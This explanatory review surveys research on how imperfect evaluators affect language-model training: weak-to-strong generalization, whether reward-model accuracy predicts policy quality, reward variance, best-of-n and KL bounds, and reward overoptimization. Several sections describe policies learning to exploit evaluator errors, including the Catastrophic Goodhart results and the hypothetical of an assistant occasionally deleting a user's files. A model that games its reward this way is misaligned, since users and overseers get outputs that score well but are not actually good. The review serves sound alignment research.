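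Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, which covers the yes-or-no tasks that Burns and colleagues used. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirements that the set be convex and that the student be able to represent the truth. Xu and colleagues consider all the teachers that could have produced a given student, for example by training on different samples of data. A student gains most reliably when its predictions are close to the average of those teachers' predictions, because it then drops the errors specific to its own teacher, though it keeps any that they all share. They prove that, in one type of regression, a large enough student comes close to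 this average.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) studies how a reward model learns from a weaker one. In its theory, proved for two-layer networks, the strong model has already learned roughly which features matter for each task, and the weak model's scores show it which direction among them to use. The strong model needs fewer examples than the weak one did, which supports the idea that weak labels draw out existing knowledge. But the weak model's errors limit how precisely the strong model can find that direction, so the teacher's accuracy does limit the student's in this theory.

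### Choosing between teachers

The teacher's accuracy does not determine how much a student gains from it. Suppose a second teacher's errors depend only on the house number and are always 2 in size. Its squared error is 4, so it is more accurate than the first teacher. A student that can use floor area and house number inherits all of that error, so its squared error is also 4, compared with 1 if it learns from the first teacher. The ranking version of the ceiling claim therefore fails for teachers as well.

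Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for squared error and students that learn linearly. For a student restricted to certain features, they show that

student's error = error it would have with correct labels + inherited part of the teacher's error.

A student can inherit anything from none to all of its teacher's error. In their own example, teachers with a squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other, which is worse than the teacher's. The house-price students with errors of 1 and 4 would also end up with errors of 3 and 6 if training on correct labels still left them with an error of 2.

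The same problem arises when a developer combines several teachers. A common approach is to give more weight to teachers with smaller errors. Li and Cai prove that this can make the inherited error larger, by any factor, than it would be with the best possible weights. This happens when the most useful teacher makes large errors that the student would not copy and only small ones that it would, because the developer then gives that teacher almost no weight.

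Without any correct labels, a developer cannot tell which of two teachers is better, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the teachers' predictions and the resulting students are identical but the correct answers differ, so the developer can only guess which situation applies. In the first, a student trained on one teacher's labels predicts worse than that teacher, with a squared error of 4.25 compared with 3.25. In the second, the same student predicts better than the teacher, with an error of 8.25 compared with 11.25. The best weights for combining the two teachers also change, from 5/8 and 3/8 to 3/8 and 5/8.

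A small set of correct labels may be enough to choose between teachers. The number needed depends on how many teachers there are and how their students' predictions differ, not on the size of the student. A developer can train a student on each teacher's labels and compare the students, rather than the teachers, on the same correctly labelled examples. The proofs behind this method do not cover ordinary fine-tuning of a language model, which is not linear.

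### Whether the student must be stronger

Most explanations of weak-to-strong generalization assume the student has some advantage, such as a better representation, stronger limits on its complexity or early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that a student can beat its teacher without any of these. In the paper's model, teacher and student are linear predictors with the same features and the same training rule, and both train until they fit their data exactly. The student trains only on new inputs that the teacher has labelled.

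Whether the student outperforms the teacher depends on how many of the teacher's examples it gets. With too few, it learns too little about the task, and with too many, it can reconstruct the teacher, including the noise the teacher picked up from its own data. In between, it can learn more of the useful pattern than of the noise. Depending on the data, the student outperforms the teacher over one range of sample sizes, over two separate ranges, or at every size below the number of features.

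Zeinalpour and Najafi also studied students with more features than their teachers. When there are fewer examples than features, adding examples can still eliminate the student's advantage over the teacher. When there are fewer features than examples, the student needs a minimum number of features to outperform the teacher, and more examples help.

This is the opposite of what happens with random flips, which average out, so more labels always bring a suitable student closer to the best rule. A fixed teacher model's mistakes are consistent, so the student learns them more precisely as it gets more labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues that found the same pattern. Beyond a certain number of teacher-labelled examples, the student's advantage over its teacher shrank toward zero, even when the student was much larger.

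## Does a reward model's held-out accuracy predict the trained policy?

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. That makes sense only if more accurate reward models produce better policies, at least on average. Counterexamples like the 99% accurate verifier that produced a useless policy aren't enough to refute this, because such cases might be rare. Researchers have therefore trained policies on many reward models and compared each policy's quality with its reward model's accuracy.

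### How strong the correlation is

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and flipped a different share of the training labels for each. Each of the ten took a turn as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, the researchers measured how often the two agreed on RewardBench's comparisons. They then trained one policy on the substitute and one on the true reward, and calculated

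share of the gain kept = gain in true reward from the substitute / gain from the true reward itself.

The policies also started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rank correlation between accuracy and the share of the gain kept was 0.75 with best-of-n and 0.61 with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The PPO runs had no KL penalty. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

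Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. The correlations are not small, but reward models of similar accuracy often trained policies of very different quality. Under PPO, the policy trained on the most accurate substitute had an average reciprocal rank of 0.52, about what it would get by always ranking second. The ten reward models differed mainly in how many labels were flipped. Public reward models also differ in their starting models, data and biases, so their accuracy probably predicts policy quality less well.

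Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested public reward models and many of their own in *RewardBench 2*. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers also had 113 reward models choose among 16 outputs from Tulu 3 8B on seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills. A reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of its choices.

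Malik and colleagues then used 17 of the reward models to train the same policy with PPO. The policy's average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before training. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of about equal quality. These policies roughly matched a model that scored 60.3 after *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. For each reward model, they reported the best checkpoint from several training settings, which may have hidden some differences, such as policies that got worse late in training.

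Shang and colleagues ran the main newer test and found an even weaker relationship. They trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, on 13 reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. They used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each output's reward with the average reward of the other outputs for the same prompt. They ran each combination three times and used a separate public reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward.

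| Study | Policy | Reward models | Training method | Relation between accuracy and policy quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 10, in 90 pairings | Best-of-n | Rank correlation 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 10, in 90 pairings | PPO | Rank correlation 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | Tulu 3 8B | 113 | Best-of-16 | Correlation 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | Tulu 3 8B | 17 | PPO | Level for scores from 49.8 to 68.5 |
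| Shang and colleagues | Four models, 1–3B | 13 | RLOO | Rank correlation below 0.4, sometimes negative |

Shang and colleagues saw similar trends when they changed the prompts, used a different reward model as the true reward, or had a GPT model judge the policies. The weak correlation is therefore not specific to ArmoRM.

The correlation between reward model accuracy and policy quality also depends on how widely the accuracies vary. If the correlation is 0.87 across a broad collection of reward models, and the relationship is linear with constant scatter, it falls to about 0.66 among models whose accuracies vary half as much and to 0.40 among those that vary a quarter as much. Accuracy is therefore least informative when a developer is choosing between the top few entries on a leaderboard, which have similar accuracies.

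### Whether high accuracy can hurt

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* makes the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. Its experiments used three T5 models, an older family of small language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers varied the reward models' accuracy by stopping their training at different points, so accuracy ranged from 49 to 69% for relevance, 64 to 77% for factuality and 44 to 70% for completeness. They then trained the policies with PPO and stopped a run if the policy moved too far from its starting point.

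In all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model in the middle of the accuracy range. The researchers suggest that the most accurate reward models led the policies to overfit. They present the results as three-dimensional surfaces, not as a correlation.

The evidence for a decline at high accuracy is weak. Three other reward models, with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, graded the finished policies. They were barely more accurate than the best reward models used in training, so small differences in the grades may reflect the graders' errors. Picking out the best run also creates a bias, because even if accuracy made no difference, the best of many runs would usually come from somewhere in the middle of the accuracy range.

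Studies with larger models mostly support a weaker conclusion, that extra accuracy stops helping. Some also find that better reward models train better policies, even when a benchmark ranks the reward models incorrectly. *Nemotron-Cascade* compared reward models of different sizes on a 7-billion-parameter policy, and the largest, with 72 billion parameters, gave the best results on a chat benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter reward model mainly taught the policy to write longer answers. The policy trained with the larger one also scored about 3% higher on AIME 2025.

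### Matching the test to the policy and the task

The correlations are weak partly because accuracy depends on which prompts and outputs a test contains. Wen and colleagues tried to address this by testing the reward model on outputs from the policy it would train. The rank correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for best-of-n, from 0.75 to 0.64.

The quality of the compared outputs mattered more. Accuracy was most informative for best-of-n when the test paired middling outputs with poor ones, and for PPO when it paired excellent outputs with middling ones. This is probably because PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model has to score better outputs as training goes on. Using more responses per prompt also made the test more predictive, even with the same annotation budget.

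Testing a reward model's accuracy on the same subject as the policy helped predict the quality of best-of-n selection, but did not reliably help with PPO. On maths, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the quality of best-of-n selection but only 0.15 with the quality of the PPO policy. The researchers suggest that training on one type of prompt affects the policy's behaviour on others.

The model a reward model is trained from can matter more than its benchmark score. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, PPO results dropped sharply when the reward model came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the policy from Tulu 3 8B, although both descend from the same pretrained model. Some of these reward models were among the highest scoring on the benchmark, yet they often failed to improve the policy at all. Reducing the KL penalty did not close the gap. Results also dropped when the reward model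 and the policy were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

A reward model's accuracy can predict policy quality much better when the benchmark tests what the policy will be graded on. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained Tulu 3 8B with GRPO on 17 reward models. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variance in policy quality, while accuracy on the paper's own test of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its test of individual users' preferences predicts performance under best-of-n and PPO better than other benchmarks do. In both cases, the researchers who built the benchmark also chose how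 to grade the policies, which makes a good match between benchmark accuracy and policy grades more likely.

A reward model can also have a serious flaw that its accuracy doesn't reveal. *R-Align* (2026) compares two language models used as reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. Each was used to train a Qwen3-8B policy under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following.

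### Checklists that train better policies

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), policies trained with a less accurate evaluator followed instructions better. For each instruction, a language model writes a list of yes-or-no requirements, such as "Is the generated text in Spanish?". Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then scores a response from 0 to 100 on every requirement, and a program checks the requirements that code can verify. Of two responses, the one with the higher weighted average of these scores counts as better.

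On RewardBench, the checklist method picked the better response for 88.5% of reasoning questions and 71.4% of safety questions. Skywork-27B, a leading reward model, scored 98.1% and 93.0%, and ArmoRM scored 97.3% and 90.5%. The researchers used each of the three to label pairs of responses, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs with DPO.

| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Checklists |
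|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, all instructions in a prompt followed | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 72.6 |
| FollowBench, all constraints satisfied | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 36.2 |

Checklists did best on the three tests of instruction following, but Skywork did best on the two general chat tests, and by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. The paper's title is therefore too broad. The judge's size does not explain the checklists' advantage, because a policy trained with the same 72-billion-parameter judge but no checklist scored only 70.3 on FollowBench and 76.1 on InFoBench. A more likely reason is that RewardBench tests a broad mix of skills, including safety, while the checklists measure whether a response does everything the user asked.

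### Reward variance

Even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy slowly. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks outputs, while most reinforcement learning algorithms also use the differences between its scores. Razin and colleagues measure those differences with the *reward variance*. For a prompt with outputs y, a policy π and scores r(y) whose average under the policy is r̄, it is

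Var = Σ π(y) × (r(y) − r̄)².

The variance of the reward model's scores on the policy's outputs equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random outputs. It is low if the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, even if it ranks all those outputs correctly.

Their first theorem covers any language model that writes one token at a time. Let T be the training time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a given amount. The theorem states that

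T ≥ c × (average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the average runs over all training prompts at the start of training. The constant c depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum length of the outputs and how strongly the network responds to changes in its parameters. The bound holds for any reward, including the true one. If the variance is 1,000 times lower, the minimum training time is ten times longer.

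Razin and colleagues prove this by showing that the gradient, which determines how the training algorithm changes the policy, shrinks toward zero along with the reward variance. They show that the gradient's rate of change is small too, so the policy stays near its starting point for a long time. The theorem gives only a minimum time for improvement, so it does not guarantee that high variance makes improvement fast.

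The second theorem applies to a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every output. For any such starting policy, there is a reward model with 100% accuracy that takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by a given amount. There is also a reward model that ranks at most a fraction 2/N of the pairs correctly, where N is the number of possible outputs, and needs a time of at most order

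1 / π(y*),

where y* is an output good enough to provide the desired improvement and π(y*) is its initial probability. This second reward model puts y* far above everything else and ranks all the other outputs in the wrong order. A more general version of the theorem covers almost any two accuracies, so at nearly every level of accuracy there are both fast and slow teachers.

The third theorem is that the best reward model depends on the starting policy. Suppose outputs y₁ and y₂ are both good, but one reward model gives a high score only to y₁ and another only to y₂. A policy that often generates y₁ but almost never y₂ learns quickly from the first reward model and arbitrarily slowly from the second. The order reverses for a policy that often generates y₂ but almost never y₁. A leaderboard that ranks reward models without reference to a policy cannot account for this.

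### A policy with three outputs

Suppose a policy produces one of three outputs, with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1. Its average true reward is 0.461. The table compares two reward models with the true reward, assuming exact gradients, very small steps and no KL penalty. Training time is in units of 1/(learning rate).

| Scores for the three outputs | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance | Time to reach a true reward of 0.8 | Eventual true reward |
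|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.01, 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.019 | 39 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.245 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 0, 0.9, 1 (the true rewards) | 3 of 3 | 0.204 | 7 | 1 |

The first reward model ranks every pair correctly, but it gives nearly the same reward to the two outputs that make up 98% of what the policy writes. The variance in its rewards comes almost entirely from the rare third output. The second reward model wrongly ranks the second output above the third, but it gives the two common outputs clearly different rewards. At the start of training, the true reward rises 77 times as fast with the second reward model as with the first, and slightly faster than when the policy trains on the true reward.

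The policy trained on the accurate reward model overtakes the one trained on the inaccurate model after about 42 units of time and eventually writes only the best output, while the other policy ends at 0.9. Which reward model is better therefore depends on how long the developer intends to train.

### Experiments on reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with RLOO, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons between the policy's own outputs and comparisons between responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A sixth ranked responses exactly as the true reward did but had low variance. The table shows four of the six and the true reward.

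| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

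Training on the perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised the true reward much more slowly than training on several less accurate ones. During roughly the first pass through the training prompts, training on one of the imperfect reward models even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward directly. This advantage disappeared with longer training, as the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell. Policies trained on the accurate reward models also reached a given true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

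After half a pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The negative correlation with accuracy reflects the choice of reward models, since the researchers deliberately included one with perfect accuracy and low variance. The correlation with variance comes from only a handful of reward models, and it was 0.41 in a repeat with the smaller Pythia-1B. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain well in both experiments, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.89.

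A reward model needs accuracy as well as high variance. In a second set of experiments, the researchers trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Training on it produced the largest rise in its own reward, but not the largest rise in the true reward. Which of the four worked best also depended on the policy, as the third theorem predicts.

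These results are about the speed of reinforcement learning, so they do not show that accuracy is unimportant in general. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so replacing scores of 0, 0.01 and 1 with 0, 0.9 and 1 would not change any selection. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. This may partly explain why accuracy predicted best-of-n performance better than PPO performance in experiments by Wen and colleagues and Malik and colleagues. DPO also uses only the order within each pair, so differences in reward variance cannot directly explain why the checklists trained better policies.

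### Dividing by the spread of the rewards

Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold without adding information, so Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. But they did this across all prompts together, while GRPO divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation, which can remove part of the effect of variance.

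The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance is a clear case. The researchers made it by multiplying the true rewards by 0.001 on half of the prompts, so the policy learned almost nothing from those prompts. GRPO would undo this, since

(0.001r − 0.001r̄) / (0.001 × standard deviation) = (r − r̄) / standard deviation.

With GRPO, this reward model would train the policy almost exactly as the true reward would. The researchers used GRPO to repeat the comparison of public reward models, but they did not repeat this experiment with it.

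Normalization helps less when rare good outputs are the reason for the low variance. In the three-output example, if the group of outputs is very large, dividing by the standard deviation reduces the second reward model's initial speed advantage from a factor of 77 to a factor of 22. But 85% of groups of eight contain no copy of the rare third output. In those groups, the only scores are 0 and 0.01, and normalization makes that difference count as much as a difference between 0 and 1. The policy then quickly learns to prefer the second output to the first.

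This works because the reward model is right about the small difference. If the difference were noise, normalization would magnify the noise just as much. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the error in GRPO's estimated gradient for a prompt has a minimum proportional to

1 / (number of outputs × reward variance),

other things being equal. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the practical effect. With a reward model's noisy scores, removing the division by the standard deviation improved both the quality and the diversity of the policy's answers. With noise-free rewards that were usually zero, it made little difference. Dr. GRPO, a variant described in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), omits the division altogether, so the scale of a prompt's rewards matters again.

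With reliable rewards, the division can speed up learning. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied maths questions with exact right-or-wrong rewards. They show that the division gives each prompt its own step size, which is larger where the variance is low. They also show that training can tolerate these larger steps because the objective curves less there. In their experiments, the division helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model but made no distinguishable difference to a 7-billion-parameter model.

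Normalizing rewards does not make accuracy a good predictor of the trained policy's quality. Shang and colleagues got similar results with GRPO, which normalizes rewards, and with RLOO. When Razin and colleagues used GRPO, which public reward model worked best still depended on the policy being trained. Differences in reward scale therefore explain at most part of why accuracy predicts poorly.

### Errors that do no harm

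Another part of the explanation is that an accuracy score counts mistakes that hardly affect training. Shang and colleagues show that an output generally loses probability if its score is below the policy's current average, so it rarely matters how far below the average a bad output scores. Mistakes about outputs the policy almost never writes also have little effect.

Some reward errors speed up training. In the three-output example, training on the true rewards brings the policy to 0.8 quickly but then takes thousands of units of time to reach 0.95. The second output is common and nearly as good as the best one, so it gains almost all the probability, and the third output's share falls to about 0.1% before it recovers. With the inaccurate scores 0, 0.01 and 1, the second output scores below the average, so training lowers its probability, and the policy reaches 0.95 after about 48 units.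 Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by such an output can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

They found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, the half points could lead it to learn only that one, while it learned both with the stricter reward. But in some other cases the half points worked and the stricter reward failed.

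These findings suggest a better test of reward models, *harm-aware accuracy*, which counts a comparison as correct if the preferred output scores highest or if every rejected output scores below the policy's average for that prompt. A developer can estimate that average from a few samples, which takes little compute compared with a training run. In Shang and colleagues' experiments, harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model that scored highest on it lost less of the possible gain. Its correlation with the gain was still below 0.4, so it can help a developer narrow the candidates but cannot replace trial training runs.

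## How far a policy can be optimized before the evaluator misleads it

Training changes the outputs an evaluator has to judge, so an evaluator that is reliable for a lightly optimized policy can become misleading as optimization continues. To predict where overoptimization begins, researchers need to measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

### KL divergence

The usual measure is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which also appears as the penalty term in RLHF. For a single prompt it is

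KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π₀ is the starting model, π is the optimized policy and log is the natural logarithm. The ratio π(y) / π₀(y) is the number of times as likely that output y has become, and the KL is the average logarithm of this ratio over the policy's own outputs. If nothing has changed, it is zero. If the policy writes only a certain 1% of what the starting model would have written, in the same proportions, every remaining output is 100 times as likely as before, and the KL is log 100 = 4.6.

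For best-of-n, researchers usually calculate the KL as

log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this is only an upper bound. It is accurate when the model rarely writes the same output twice in n attempts, as with essays. But if a model has only two possible answers, each with a 50% chance, the true KL of best-of-n never exceeds log 2 = 0.69, while the formula grows without limit.

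Held-out accuracy becomes less informative as the KL grows, because the policy can come to write mostly outputs that a test set is unlikely to contain. In the earlier example, the starting model writes a certain wrong output once in 10,000 attempts, and that output outscores everything else. A policy with a KL of 0.6 can write it one time in ten, and a policy with a KL of 9.2 can write it every time.

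### How best-of-n magnifies a small error

The KL limits only an average, so a policy can stay close to its starting model overall and still make a few outputs thousands of times as likely. Best-of-n cannot do this. An output can win only if it is among the n that the developer drew, and the chance of drawing it at least once is at most n times its original probability. For any error e(y) that is never negative, it follows that

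average error on chosen outputs ≤ n × average error on the starting model's outputs.

An average error of 0.02 can therefore grow to at most 0.32 at n = 16. At n = 50 the limit reaches 1, which is uninformative for an error that always lies between 0 and 1.

The worst case is plausible. If 2% of the starting model's outputs are bad but outscore everything else, 28% of batches of 16 contain at least one, and the evaluator picks it. If the 2% are instead good outputs that score too low, they are rarer among the outputs the evaluator picks than among those the model generates. The evaluator's average error on a test set is the same in both cases.

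Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, apply the same argument to reward models. They measure the error on pairs of the starting model's outputs, which is 1 minus the accuracy on pairs, and judge a policy by its *win rate*, the chance that its output is better than a random output from the starting model. By the evaluator's own scores, best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1) if there are no ties. The true win rate can be lower by at most n times the pairwise error, so

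true win rate ≥ n/(n + 1) − n × pairwise error.

With 98% accuracy on pairs, the guaranteed win rate peaks at 74% when n = 6. It falls to 62% at n = 16 and is below 50%, the win rate without any selection, from n = 23 onward.

The formula guarantees some improvement only if the accuracy exceeds about 92%. Few reward models are that accurate on pairs from a single policy. One that Razin and colleagues trained on the policy's own outputs ranked only 66% of such pairs correctly. Selection with reward models like this often helps anyway, because their errors are rarely arranged in the worst possible way. The formula shows how quickly a guarantee can disappear, but it does not predict what will happen.

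A developer can draw n outputs and choose at random from a top-scoring fraction of them, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. If that fraction is a tenth, no output becomes more than about ten times as likely, however large n is. Sriraman and Block prove that this method has nearly the best possible worst-case win rate when the developer chooses the fraction well. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes within a logarithmic factor of the same standard.

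The idea predates language-model alignment. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested a version called *quantilization*, which Jessica Taylor had proposed in 2016. Carey's agents imitated the human demonstrations that scored highest on a flawed reward in two simulated control tasks and a pinball game. In all three, they achieved a higher true score than agents trained to maximize the flawed reward. But they clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations only in the hopping-robot task. In the other two, the method protected against bad outcomes but brought little improvement over imitation.

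### Regret bounds

Developers also want to know how much true reward they lose by optimizing an imperfect evaluator instead of the true reward. This loss is the *regret*. The most general bound on it assumes that the evaluator's score for any output differs from the true reward by at most ε. Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the policy that maximizes the evaluator's score. The regret splits into three parts:

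1. The evaluator may underrate π*, by at most ε.
2. By the evaluator's scores, π* is no better than π̂, so this part is at most zero.
3. The evaluator may overrate π̂, by at most ε.

The regret is therefore at most 2ε, twice the largest error, and can come arbitrarily close to that bound. Suppose the best output is worth 0.6 and scores just under 0.5, while another is worth 0.4 and scores 0.5. Choosing the higher score then gives a regret of 0.2, from an error of about 0.1 on each output. *Reasoning without Regret* (2025) derives a bound with the same factor of two for errors in an agent's estimates of its future reward.

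The bound is correct but rarely useful. ε is the largest error on any output the policy could write, including nonsense that no test set contains, so developers cannot measure it. For a verifier that gives 0 or 1, a single wrong verdict on any output makes ε equal to 1. The upper bound on regret is then 2, although regret can never exceed 1.

Developers can measure an evaluator's average error, so a bound based on it would be much more practical. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use the average squared difference between the evaluator's score and the true reward on the starting model's outputs. Best-of-n can multiply this average by at most n, so its square root, the typical error, grows by a factor of at most √n. A typical error of 0.05 can become 0.2 at n = 16 and 1 at n = 400. Drawing more outputs also makes it more likely that they include a good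 one, so the total regret can fall and then rise. Huang, Block and colleagues construct cases in which the regret grows about as fast as √n, so a low average error does not ensure a low regret.

They also prove that no other way of using the scores can fully escape the problem. Let C be the average number of times as likely that a better policy's outputs are under that policy as under the starting model. For any selection method, there are cases in which the regret compared with that policy is at least

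¼ × √C × typical error.

If the better policy writes only the best 1% of the starting model's outputs, C is 100, and any method can lose at least 0.125 when the evaluator's typical error is 0.05. Reducing this minimum loss requires either a more accurate evaluator or a starting model that writes good outputs more often.

Huang, Block and colleagues designed a selection method that comes within a constant factor of this limit. It penalizes the policy for making outputs much more likely, and the penalty is harsher than KL for outputs that were originally rare. On grade-school maths with a weak reward model, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the new method's accuracy levelled off without falling. The new method's advantage is smaller in practice than the theory suggests. According to Sriraman and Block, best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better than the new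 method in these experiments or needed fewer samples.

Sriraman and Block found their more favourable result for best-of-n by measuring win rates instead of average reward. A win rate measures how often one output beats another, not by how much. An assistant that occasionally deletes a user's files could have an excellent win rate and a terrible average reward, even when pairwise error is low.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

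Reinforcement learning has no built-in limit like the factor n. It can train a policy to always write an output that the starting model wrote once in a million attempts, which is how policies come to depend on exploitable errors in the evaluator. Many developers rely on a KL penalty to prevent this.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that how well a KL penalty protects against evaluator error depends on how common extreme errors are. Suppose the evaluator overrates the starting model's outputs by more than t with probability 1/t², so that errors above 1,000 occur once in a million outputs. A policy that writes such outputs 1% of the time raises its average score by at least about 10, with a KL divergence from the starting model of only 0.08. Writing outputs with errors above a million once in 100,000 attempts raises the score by at least as much, with a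 KL of only 0.00015. The policy can therefore reach any average score with almost no KL, while its true reward is no better than the starting model's.

The result is different if errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An error above 1,000 is then so improbable that a policy would need a KL divergence of about 5,000 to produce such outputs 1% of the time. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if extreme errors are this rare, errors are independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit.

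They found that scores from two reward models mostly looked normally distributed, which suggests that extreme errors were rare. They also searched for strings that would earn very high scores from one of the models, Starling 7B. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 but raise its average score by only 0.03, which makes this a very inefficient way to exploit the evaluator. In practice, though, errors are unlikely to be independent of quality. If a reward model overrates long answers, for example, a policy can raise its average score by writing longer answers, even if none of them earns an extreme score.

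### The curves from 2022

None of these bounds predicts how much the true reward will rise or when it will start to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this systematically, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3-era policies against the smaller models. Coste and colleagues later used this design in their work on ensembles.

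With d = √KL, the true reward (relative to the starting model) closely followed

- d(a − bd) for best-of-n
- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, a measures how much optimization helps at the start, and b determines how quickly the evaluator's errors erode that benefit. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

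If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the slope of the best-of-n curve is 1 − 0.5d. The true reward therefore peaks at d = 2 (a KL of 4) and returns to zero at d = 4 (a KL of 16).

| Outputs drawn (n) | KL | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16 | 0 |

The peak is very flat. Drawing 16 outputs gives 90% of the best possible gain with about a ninth of the compute, and overshooting to 1,000 loses only 5%. A developer who uses best-of-n with a moderate n therefore risks little with an evaluator like this one, even without knowing exactly where the peak is.

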